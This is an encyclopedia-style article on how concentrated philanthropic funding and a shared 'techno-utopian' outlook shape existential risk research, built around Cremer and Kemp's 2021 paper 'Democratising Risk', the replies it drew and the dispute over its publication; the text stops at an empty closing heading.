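# Funding concentration and diversity of views in existential risk research: the critique from inside the field

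## What is existential risk research, and who built it?

Existential risk research is the academic and nonprofit study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers study nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but they focus mostly on artificial intelligence. The field is small and young, and a few people who grew rich in the technology industry have paid for much of it. Some of its own researchers argue that this dependence and a shared philosophical outlook narrow what the field studies. *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, is the best-known version of this criticism.

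### The basic terms

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first outcome is clear enough, but people disagree about the second because someone has to decide what humanity's potential is.

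Bostrom's own answer leans heavily on technology. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorted existential risks into four classes:

- Human extinction.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", meaning something close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity gets there in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
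- Subsequent ruination, in which it gets there in good shape and later loses everything.

Under this scheme, a peaceful civilisation that permanently stopped inventing things would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

*Global catastrophic risk* is a wider and less loaded term. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field up to 2020, collects several definitions. The most concrete sets the threshold at the death of about 10% of the world's population, or comparable damage. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would far exceed that threshold, but it would count as existential only if the survivors never recovered.

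To someone who cares mainly about people now alive, those two outcomes differ in degree. For Bostrom the gap is enormous because of how many people could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, then saves a hundred million lives in expectation, without counting space colonies or digital minds. The calculation rests on Bostrom's stated assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that it makes no difference when a person lives or whether that person would otherwise have existed. If we drop the last assumption and count only the eight billion or so people alive today, the same cut in risk saves about eighty lives in expectation.

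In this field, *AI risk* means the possibility that AI systems cause a catastrophe on such a scale, by pursuing goals their makers never intended or by giving people new means of destruction. *AI safety* is research on how to prevent that catastrophe.

### From one philosopher's papers to a field

Scientists worried about human extinction long before Bostrom did. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and in 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan publicised the theory of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks out the sun. Most of these warnings concerned one particular danger. SJ Beard and Émile Torres date the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper because it treated all such dangers as one class, defined by what humanity would lose. Neither is a detached observer, since Beard works at one of the field's main centres and Torres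 has become one of longtermism's fiercest critics. But their dating is uncontroversial, and Cremer and Kemp also use it.

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which brought philosophers together with mathematicians, economists and computer scientists. Its books did much to bring the subject to the general public, particularly Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and then declined to renew its remaining contracts. The faculty might give a different account, but if the statement is right, the field's founding institute closed because its university stopped it from raising money, not because donors lost interest.

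Cambridge's counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, dates from 2012. Its projects cover environmental as well as technological dangers, according to a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. In 2018 a group there that included an ecologist, a geneticist and a cosmologist proposed classifying catastrophes by which vital system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why nobody stops it. Under that scheme a researcher can study the food supply without first deciding whether a volcano or a war will disrupt it. Beard and Torres count this work as part of a "third wave" of the field, more interested in complex systems and less committed to any one ethical theory. Other organisations appeared in the same decade, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns and gives grants.

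### Effective altruism and longtermism

The field expanded between Bostrom's first papers and that third wave, and effective altruism contributed a great deal to its growth. Effective altruism is a movement and a body of advice about giving. Its members try to do the most good they can per unit of money or time. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary, a critic, traces its first formulation to two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Effective altruists began with global poverty and soon added factory farming. Some of them then reasoned that if everyone's welfare counts equally, and most people who will ever live have not been born yet, the largest gains must lie in the future.

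Nick Beckstead developed that argument at length in his doctoral thesis in philosophy. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) reports that Ord and MacAskill began to use the word "longtermism" for the view, which had many adherents at the Future of Humanity Institute. In its mild form, longtermism holds that improving the long-run future is an important moral aim. Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some important choices, the best option is the one with the best expected effect on the far future, even when another option would do more for people alive now.

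Effective altruists brought money and recruits to existential risk research and soon made up much of the field. Beard and Torres wrote that in 2020 longtermist effective altruists were a large share of its scholars, "maybe a significant majority". Both knew the field well, but this was their impression rather than a count.

### Why AI came first

In 2002, Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by likelihood and put AI fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humanity might be living in. The AI risk he listed was a "badly programmed superintelligence", meaning a machine far cleverer than any person. His example was a machine that, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. He offered the ranking only as a starting point for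 discussion.

By 2013 the argument was more precise. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so the odds that one of them wipes it out in the next hundred are low. We have no comparable record of surviving new technologies. Most of the danger this century should therefore come from future inventions, and Bostrom named biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. This reasoning makes AI one of three candidates but doesn't show which is the most dangerous.

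Effective altruists choose between problems by comparing their importance, neglectedness (how little money and effort others already spend on them) and tractability (how much extra effort would achieve). Thousands of people already worked on nuclear security and climate change, but hardly anyone worked on how to give a superintelligent machine human values, so one more researcher would make more difference there. Beard and Torres point out that a person could accept this argument without thinking that AI is the most likely cause of disaster.

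The premise about neglect has since weakened. The Future of Humanity Institute observed in its closing statement that AI companies and government agencies now pursue questions that were once marginal work in a single philosophy department. AI risk has meanwhile become more important, since AI systems have grown far more capable. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher whose work Beard and Torres discuss, gave a less flattering explanation for the field's preference for some risks over others. Kuhlemann called AI and similar dangers "sexy risks" because they strike suddenly, fit neatly into existing academic disciplines, and flatter human ingenuity. Soil erosion has none of these features. If Kuhlemann is right, researchers might have focused on AI even without donors' influence.

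### Who pays, and how

A philanthropic grant is money that a donor gives away for a stated purpose. Very rich donors usually set up a foundation or hire an adviser rather than pick each recipient themselves. The staff choose broad causes, look for people worth supporting within each, and decide or recommend how much to give.

The largest funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), works this way. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana (GiveWell, 2017). It also funds malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and much else. Coefficient Giving (2025) explains that its staff use measurements where they can, as with lead in children's blood, and otherwise rely on qualitative comparison and ranking, as with the probability of a catastrophe from bioterrorism. Existential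 risk is mostly of the second sort, so the judgement and existing beliefs of a few grantmakers carry more weight here than in most of philanthropy.

Three other donors recur in the field's history. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the internet-calling service Skype, co-founded the Cambridge centre. Elon Musk, of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in its early days. Cremer and Kemp also list him as a funder of the Oxford institute and a member of the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, backed a $25 million AI safety programme at the Future of Life Institute.

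Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the last to join the field and stayed the shortest time. In February 2022, FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion, according to *Future Fund*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Beckstead, who had written the thesis on the far future, ran the FTX Foundation. He and MacAskill, two of the people who had done most to develop longtermism, were both on the fund's team and helped decide which longtermist projects received money.

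The fund lasted nine months. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a balance sheet from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which suggested that Alameda relied heavily on a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw money that FTX did not have. According to Fortune (2024), FTX had been passing customer deposits to Alameda to cover trading losses and lavish spending. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's team resigned that week, and Fortune (2022) reported their warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Researchers who had planned around that money had to find other funding or do without.

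After Bankman-Fried's trial, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced in March 2024 that he had been sentenced to 25 years in prison. He lost an appeal in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

### Two insiders and two claims

Cremer and Kemp published their paper in December 2021, while the FTX fortune was still growing. Cremer was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Kemp was a research associate at the Cambridge centre. According to CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities institute, Kemp has a doctorate in international relations and worked for several years as an economist. Both were insiders, working at institutions that the donors named in their footnote had helped to found or fund. They called growing attention to human extinction "commendable and overdue" and did not want the field to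 shut down.

Critics like Cremer and Kemp make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a few donors and their advisers pay for most of the field, and that researchers who depend on these funders avoid work that might displease them. The second is that a single framework, which Cremer and Kemp call the "techno-utopian approach", dominates the field. They say it combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism (the more well-being in the universe, the better, including that of people not yet born) and transhumanism (people should use technology to overcome their biological limits).

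Concentrated funding and a narrow range of views can each exist without the other. A hundred independent donors might all fund the same framework, and a single open-minded donor might fund twenty. Bostrom published the founding definition of existential risk in 2002, and Open Philanthropy began to support AI safety in 2015, so its donors can't have created the framework. They could still have kept it dominant by hiring and promoting the people who held it.

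Cremer and Kemp suggest roughly such a link when they write that the techno-utopian worldview seems to resonate with key funders. Their example is Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, whose essays on the "most important century" strongly echo that worldview in their reading. The resemblance may well be real, but funders and researchers would also think alike if the researchers had persuaded the funders, and Bostrom started more than a decade earlier.

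## What does "Democratising Risk" argue?

*Democratising Risk* is mostly about the intellectual framework that Cremer and Kemp think the field's donors favour. It covers the donors themselves only in a footnote that lists them and in a few sentences elsewhere. Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers built one contestable picture of a good future into the definition of existential risk, and that this picture affects which dangers researchers study and what they tell governments to do.

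### The techno-utopian approach

The three parts of the techno-utopian approach support one another. In the transhumanist vision of a good future, people or their successors, perhaps running as computer simulations, live much longer and richer lives than ours. Under total utilitarianism, the value of that future is the sum of the value of those lives. Strong longtermism holds that this total value gives us a duty to protect that future. Cremer and Kemp add that doing so may call for "exceptional actions".

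Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives excludes simulated people, and including them makes the total far larger. He also estimated that computers built across our local group of galaxy clusters could run 10<sup>38</sup> conscious beings per century, and that wider expansion could bring the number of happy simulated lives to 10<sup>58</sup>. Cremer and Kemp complain that, on this view, people matter as "containers" of well-being.

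Few writers fully accept all of this. Cremer and Kemp therefore call the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model of what many varied cases have in common. They compare it to capitalism, a useful term even though no two capitalist countries are alike. This is a fair way to describe a school of thought, but it makes the critique hard to assess. A researcher who rejects transhumanism can reply that the paper is about somebody else, and Cremer and Kemp can answer that their objections apply to whichever parts the researcher accepts. Their charges are easier to judge one at a time, against particular texts.

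Cremer and Kemp counted citations to show that the approach dominates the field. On 10 May 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,046 citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined, and 24 for a 2018 paper by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas that proposed a rival framework. Cremer and Kemp admit that the comparison is imperfect, but it is worse than that, because Bostrom's papers had been collecting citations for about nineteen and eight years, and the rival paper for less than three. Counted per paper per year, Bostrom's lead shrinks from 44:1 to about 4:1. The totals also include citations by critics, including Cremer and Kemp themselves.

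"Democratising Risk" draws better evidence from the field's popular books. It argues that *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* all share much of the same vision. It also points out that the rival frameworks classify risks differently but don't redefine existential risk, so even researchers who dislike Bostrom's philosophy tend to use his term.

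### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp think that few people today hold these beliefs. They cite a survey of philosophers in which only 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Utilitarians are a subset of consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a smaller subset. In a 2007 survey answered by 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

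This is thin evidence about the public. Philosophers are an odd sample, and a survey of transhumanists can't show how many other people share their views, as Cremer and Kemp concede. The two studies of lay opinion they cite gave mixed results that depended on context or question framing. The paper's conclusion that techno-utopianism is "likely a rare view" is plausible, but in 2021 nobody had measured how common it was.

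"Democratising Risk" acknowledges that an unpopular view can still be correct. But it argues that a field that advises governments shouldn't rely entirely on one moral theory when philosophers haven't settled which is right. It notes that the field's influence was already growing. A report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had referred to Ord.

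A reader on the EA Forum, where Cremer and Kemp posted the paper, made the good point in reply that people can reach the field's conclusions without its philosophy. The reader's example was someone who wants eight billion unmodified humans to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and who gives future people 1% of the weight of people alive today. The reader thought this person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian for many practical purposes.

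If each life lasts a century, 100,000 years would hold eight trillion lives, which count as eighty billion after the discount. Extinction would then be about eleven times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. But cutting the probability of extinction by 10<sup>−8</sup> would be worth only about 900 lives to this person, compared with the hundred million in Bostrom's most cautious estimate. Moderate values therefore support most of the field's work on large and likely dangers, but not trading many present lives for a minuscule cut in risk.

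Cremer, at least, seems comfortable with the moderate position. In answers to early reviewers, Cremer wrote that both authors were longtermists, though probably not of the techno-utopian kind, and that researchers who wanted to keep working within the approach should be free to do so.

### What a tiny reduction in risk is worth

Cremer and Kemp illustrate the approach with a calculation from Bostrom's 2013 paper, which they mistakenly attribute to his 2002 paper. It uses *expected value*, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. In their paraphrase, if there is a 1% chance that 10<sup>54</sup> people will come to exist, then lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point has a hundred billion times the expected value of saving a billion lives.

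Those numbers do not match:

- A 1% chance of 10<sup>54</sup> people is 10<sup>52</sup> people in expectation.
- A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 10<sup>−20</sup>.
- Multiplying the two gives 10<sup>32</sup> lives.
- A hundred billion times a billion lives is 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup>, or only 10<sup>20</sup>.

The inputs give a trillion times more lives than the stated result. Units explain a little of the gap, because Bostrom's 10<sup>54</sup> counted years of simulated life rather than people, and he equated it with 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. Correcting for this gives 10<sup>30</sup> lives, still ten billion times more than the figure in Bostrom's own sentence.

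The slip does no harm to Bostrom's argument, which only requires the number to be enormous. But that should make us uneasy, because if the answer can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without anyone needing to change their mind, the calculation does very little to constrain the guesses that go into it.

Cremer and Kemp make a similar complaint, that someone has to choose what to value and guess the probabilities, and the arithmetic then makes these choices look objective. They also raise a puzzle called *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger who claims to be a wizard offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying, but the prize is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers set a threshold of plausibility and ignore risks below it.

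One commenter thought this unfair because Bostrom and others sympathetic to the approach had drawn attention to the puzzle themselves and done much of the work on it. A strict probability threshold might also imply that nobody should vote, since a single vote has less than a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election in most US states. Neither side has a good solution, and Cremer and Kemp didn't claim to have one.

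Researchers on AI usually avoid the puzzle by arguing that an AI catastrophe this century is too likely to ignore. Cremer and Kemp call that a side-step. For AI, the argument seems good enough, since a person who believes in a 5% chance of disaster doesn't need astronomical numbers to justify acting. The question is then whether the 5% is credible.

The size of the future is also open to dispute. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts based on a paper of the same name, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that researchers have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. Thorstad begins with cumulative risk, the total risk over all future centuries. Surviving this century is worth a billion years of future lives only if later centuries are very safe. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If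 extinction stayed that likely in every century, a humanity that survived this one could expect to last about five more centuries, rather than ten million. Ord expects the risk to fall once humanity learns to manage its technology, so the astronomical figures also depend on that forecast.

### Extinction and lost potential

Bostrom's definition of existential risk has the merit of stating openly that a good future means technological maturity. Ord tried to leave open what a good future is. In *The Precipice*, he defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential, whatever that turns out to be. He argues that humanity should first reduce the dangers to a very low level, which he calls "existential security", and then take its time over a "Long Reflection" about what to do with its future.

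Cremer and Kemp object that this gets the order wrong, because we can't identify threats to our potential, or know that we have made it safe, until we know what that potential is. They accept that almost everyone would rule out some futures, including extinction, but people disagree about others. Ord puts a permanent return to life without agriculture in the same class of catastrophe as extinction, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that someone who cares mainly about virtue, freedom or equality has to agree.

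A commenter replied that nearly half of all children would die in such a world, and called that abhorrent. This is a strong reply because it shows that permanent collapse would be terrible by ordinary standards, without relying on posthumans or large numbers. But Cremer and Kemp were disputing whether collapse belongs in the same category as extinction, and the reply doesn't show that it does.

The definitions are also vague. Nobody has specified how much potential humanity must lose, how permanent the loss must be, or how probable an event must be before it counts as an existential risk. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, although it includes disasters that people would survive.

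Cremer and Kemp propose to divide the subject into four:

- *Extinction ethics* covers whether human extinction would be bad, and why.
- *Existential ethics* covers which forms of society are good, and therefore what would count as ruining the future.
- The study of *catastrophic risks* covers what could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely it is.
- The study of *extinction risks* covers what makes human extinction more likely, including such catastrophes.

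The first two are mostly philosophy and the other two mostly science. When Cremer and Kemp republished the paper in September 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, they kept this scheme but reworded the description of existential ethics to stress how societies should organise themselves in the present.

The attraction is that people with different values could use the same results. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it would cause, and gives no weight to the billions who would never be born. She and Bostrom could still use the same estimate of the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone.

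The division works well for viruses and asteroids but less well for AI. Some outcomes that AI researchers fear would leave people alive but with no say over their future. Anyone estimating the probability of such a disaster must first decide what counts as one, which is a question of existential ethics. Cremer and Kemp concede that the four subjects overlap and that values will always play some part in risk analysis. A sympathetic reader suspected that changing the definitions might not alter many decisions, since most disagreement about probabilities comes from different expectations of how events will unfold.

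### Which catastrophes count?

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the worst disasters in history were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because humanity recovered from them. In the 2013 paper he warned against spending limited resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Cremer and Kemp read these passages as implying that a catastrophe which kills hundreds of millions of people but leaves the long-term future intact deserves little of the field's attention. Ord, who is more moderate, distinguishes direct existential risks from "risk factors", such as great-power war, which make a direct risk more likely. He would put some resources into both.

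Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands societies well enough to draw these lines. Economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead, and historians can't say whether a single global catastrophe could change the course of humanity. They argue that it is therefore naive to ask whether climate change "is" an existential risk. Researchers should ask how much, and by what plausible routes, it raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the world's weaknesses and other troubles.

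"Democratising Risk" warns that a field that keeps looking for one hazard to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction", and argues that this habit favours AI for a bad reason. The large amount of data on climate change limits the stories anyone can tell about how warming might kill everybody, but there were hardly any data to rule out stories about superintelligence. Ord himself called the case for AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

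Part of this argument is now dated. Cremer and Kemp described AI risk as resting on assumptions about "a system that has never been built". Researchers can now run experiments on very capable AI systems, so they have far more evidence than they did in 2021 about how such systems behave and misbehave. But no experiment has measured the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and accounts of how a misbehaving system would do so still involve a lot of conjecture.

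Their alternative question is also hard to answer. To estimate how much climate change adds to the likelihood of extinction, a researcher would need the same knowledge of how societies collapse that Cremer and Kemp say nobody has. Their argument gives funders good reason to support work on a wider range of dangers, but little help with ranking them, which a funder with a fixed budget has to do.

### Harm from the response

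Disaster researchers break risk into parts. A *hazard* is something that could do damage, such as a volcanic eruption. *Exposure* is who and what is in its way, and *vulnerability* is how easily they are harmed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also includes *response risk*, the danger from measures taken against the original problem.

Cremer and Kemp argue that existential risk texts mostly discuss hazards and so miss some risks. Ord's book covers supervolcanoes, but a much smaller eruption could cause a catastrophe if it struck infrastructure that the whole world relies on. Similarly, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet looks fairly harmless on a list of things that might kill everyone. But if people depended on the spraying for decades and a nuclear war then stopped it, all the warming that the particles had masked would arrive at once.

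"Democratising Risk" acknowledges that colleagues had begun to fill the gap. Liu, Lauta and Maas base their framework on vulnerability and exposure, and a 2018 Cambridge scheme classifies catastrophes by which vital system fails. But neither had been used much, and neither dealt with response risk.

Cremer and Kemp give response risk more space than any other danger. Governments often use emergencies to take powers that they then keep. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became part of the legal basis for mass surveillance. Fear of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear strike. Cremer and Kemp call this tendency the "Stomp Reflex", and note that the threat of human extinction would give governments a stronger excuse for it than any earlier threat. They cite one study of natural disasters, which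 found that more people died where governments had more emergency powers, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The finding is suggestive, but badly governed countries may have both more emergency powers and more deaths.

Cremer and Kemp's main example from inside the field is Bostrom's *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom imagines that inventors may one day discover something so destructive and so easy to make that civilisation almost certainly falls unless governments change drastically. Stabilising such a world, he writes, "would require greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance". In one version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officers watch the feeds and send in police or drones. Cremer and Kemp say Bostrom's paper "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance".

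Several readers protested that Bostrom's claim is conditional. He says he doesn't know whether the world is vulnerable in this way, but argues that if it is, surveillance might be one of the few ways out. He also discusses at some length how despots could abuse such a system. Cremer replied that whether ideas might justify extreme actions depends on who reads Bostrom and how, not on what he intended. Bostrom published in a policy journal, with a box headed "Policy Implications", and presented the idea in a TED talk and on a popular podcast. He ended a magazine article by telling readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilise civilisation.

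The critics are right about what Bostrom wrote, and Cremer and Kemp should have stated his condition in the body of their text instead of answering it in a footnote. Cremer is right that a hedge in a journal offers little protection once a politician finds the idea useful. But if Bostrom's work is to be judged by how readers interpret it, so should "Democratising Risk". Some forum readers took the paper as a case for shrinking the economy, and the reply was that it takes no position on that, which appeals to what Cremer and Kemp meant.

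### Stopping a technology

Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers so seldom discuss how to stop new technologies if most of the risk comes from them. They blame *technological determinism*, the belief that technology advances along its own path whatever people decide. Bostrom has conjectured that unless technological development ceases, humanity will eventually acquire every important basic capability. Others think that military and economic competition leaves states little choice, and many effective altruists regard bans as too hard to be worth the effort. All three views lead people to drop the option of stopping.

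Researchers in the field usually recommend *differential technological development* instead, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which unbuilt technologies will prove dangerous. They also cite weather modification as a case in which states did hold back. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, but research on weather modification seems to have dwindled after a 1976 convention prohibited its military use.

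AI is Cremer and Kemp's main example. Ord considers it the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years. Cremer and Kemp say that this estimate relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, and they question whether such a survey can establish that AI is an existential risk at all, since expertise in building AI systems doesn't make someone a good forecaster of human extinction. Ord recommends research and development on "aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can and that acts on human values. In Cremer and Kemp's view, he is advising humanity to develop the technology he fears most. A British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, repeated his recommendation in a report for policymakers. Ord accepts that slowing or halting development could help to avoid the danger, but his book doesn't recommend moratoria,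 citizen surveys or transparency rules.

In a footnote, Cremer and Kemp note that the field is often quite willing to stop dangerous research in biology, such as "gain-of-function" experiments that make a pathogen more infectious or deadly. They allow that bans may be more feasible in biology than in AI, but they had seen no convincing argument for this. They also suggest that techno-utopians need AI for the future they want and have no use for deadlier viruses.

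Feasibility probably explains more than "Democratising Risk" allows. Few companies stand to lose from a ban on gain-of-function work, whereas AI is worth a great deal of money. One reader also pointed out that AI developers are spread around the world and that experts disagree about whether slowing down would help. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would probably require asking the people involved.

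The most common complaint on the forum was that Cremer and Kemp rejected differential development without first presenting the case for it. A commenter called Rubi asked how more than twenty reviewers could have failed to supply that case. Cremer answered that arguments for the idea exist but lack the peer-reviewed support that a cornerstone of policy should have, and that no paper can deal with every counterargument. Rubi replied that dealing with the most obvious one would have been enough. Rubi's argument is stronger, because one country or company can pay for safety research by itself, whereas a moratorium fails if a single capable state ignores it. Cremer and Kemp may have a good answer to this, but they didn't give one.

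Another reader noticed that the moratoria Cremer and Kemp want researchers to consider might have to be enforced by the kind of strong global governance they warn against. Without it, the United States, China and Russia would be unlikely to all give up a powerful technology.

Later events illustrate this tension and show how quickly the charge of determinism became outdated. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest projects for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, replied that month in *Time* with "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" (cited in *Views on AI aren't binary*, 2023). Yudkowsky has been a transhumanist for decades, so wanting a technological utopia evidently doesn't commit a person to building AI as soon as possible. His article also shows that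 stopping a technology has response risks, since he wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban he proposed.

So the claim that people in the field refuse to consider stopping AI is now false. It was too strong even in 2021, when a commenter reported regularly seeing proposals within the community to stop or regulate AI development. Cremer and Kemp nevertheless left the passage on Ord and moratoria unchanged in the 2024 version. The passage may still be fair as criticism of *The Precipice*, but it was out of date as a description of the field. Their other question about AI, who gets to decide how much risk is acceptable, has become more pressing.

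### Who should decide?

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to have a large part in that decision. Researchers would submit policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies, in which members of the public study and debate an issue, and would wait for wider approval before anyone acted on them. The field would also recruit people with different values and backgrounds, partly because diverse groups may reach better answers. Cremer and Kemp argue that voters would make policy safer because people are unlikely to accept a policy that might kill them, and they cite evidence that democracies avoid famines and fight fewer wars. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have proposed far-reaching measures, including laws against the destruction of ecosystems.

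Rubi pointed out that Cremer and Kemp never discuss how future generations would take part. This is a serious omission in a field that exists largely to protect people who can't yet vote. Self-interest may well lead voters to reject a dangerous experiment next year, but it gives them much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster in the next century. Another reader wondered what it would mean to democratise research, as opposed to policy, since Cremer and Kemp presumably don't want randomly chosen citizens to carry out the studies.

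Readers also complained that the paper takes on too much. It runs from population ethics through disaster science to the fall of the Roman Republic, and Rubi thought that it often asserted a case and added a citation where it should have argued. Cremer replied that a critique of a whole framework has to be broad, because a paper on differential development alone would cover only that topic. Cremer said one reviewer had asked for both a focus on a single section and a comparison of the approach with its alternatives. Cremer suggested reading the paper much like a research agenda, as a list of questions the field had yet to answer. The summary of a later podcast interview, Critiques of EA's *Democratizing Risk and EA with Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp* (2023), reduces the critique to the claims that most of the public doesn't share the dominant approach and that this approach may make large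 catastrophes more likely.

The defence works for the sections on definitions and risk assessment, which consist mostly of questions and references to methods that other fields already use. It works less well for the verdict that the techno-utopian approach is too risky to rely on, because that is an answer rather than a question. "Democratising Risk" says the approach is prone to "an especially high level of response risk", but in the same sentence declines to compare it with any other.

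## What happened when the paper was written and published?

Cremer and Kemp put "Democratising Risk" on SSRN, a website where academics share papers that usually haven't been peer reviewed, on 28 December 2021. Cremer announced it at about the same time in an EA Forum post titled "Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics". Most of the post was about how people had treated Cremer and Kemp while they were writing the paper, and this started the argument. Cremer accused unnamed senior colleagues of trying to stop the paper because they were afraid of losing funding.

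The date, the authors' affiliations and the comments under the post are on record, but the events Cremer described took place in private conversations and are not. The post didn't name the people who had allegedly tried to block publication or reproduce any of their messages. Cremer later explained that she withheld names to keep the debate on incentives rather than individuals. That is a decent reason, but it means the central accusation rests on the word of two people who were involved in the dispute.

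### Twenty-eight drafts

Cremer and Kemp published the 28th version of the paper. They wrote in their post that more than twenty people had reviewed drafts, and that they had picked about half of these reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. These numbers are approximate, since Cremer guessed in a later comment that it was version 26 "or something" and that about thirty people had commented.

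According to the post, many effective altruists had judged the paper on its arguments, disagreed politely and improved it, while others had accused Cremer and Kemp of lacking academic rigour and harbouring bad intentions. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether they should publish at all, whether funders in the movement would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the authors they criticised would be upset.

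Their most serious charge concerned a group of reviewers, often senior scholars. These reviewers first told them that the critique was invalid, saying that the community was already intellectually diverse and welcomed criticism, and that the techno-utopian approach either did not exist or did not dominate. According to the post, they then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending key funders. They said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. If this is accurate, it is embarrassing for the reviewers, because it is hard to believe both that a community welcomes criticism and that a critical paper will cost an institute its funding.

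Cremer and Kemp then added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." Some readers later wrote of threats to defund the two, but Cremer and Kemp had reported in the post that colleagues expected such a threat, not that any funder had made one.

Other people agreed with the paper but kept quiet. Cremer wrote that many effective altruists had thanked her and Kemp privately and said they would not have dared to write it. Some had reached similar conclusions independently but asked not to be named. Cremer and Kemp had themselves considered publishing anonymously.

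The post also accused reviewers of a double standard, saying they demanded far more proof for the case for democracy than anyone had demanded for differential technological development or for ranking problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. According to the post, the movement had adopted both ideas with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them. This complaint doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and outsiders can partly check it by comparing the literature on each idea. Reviewers could have applied a double standard even if the paper was weak.

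### What the funders said

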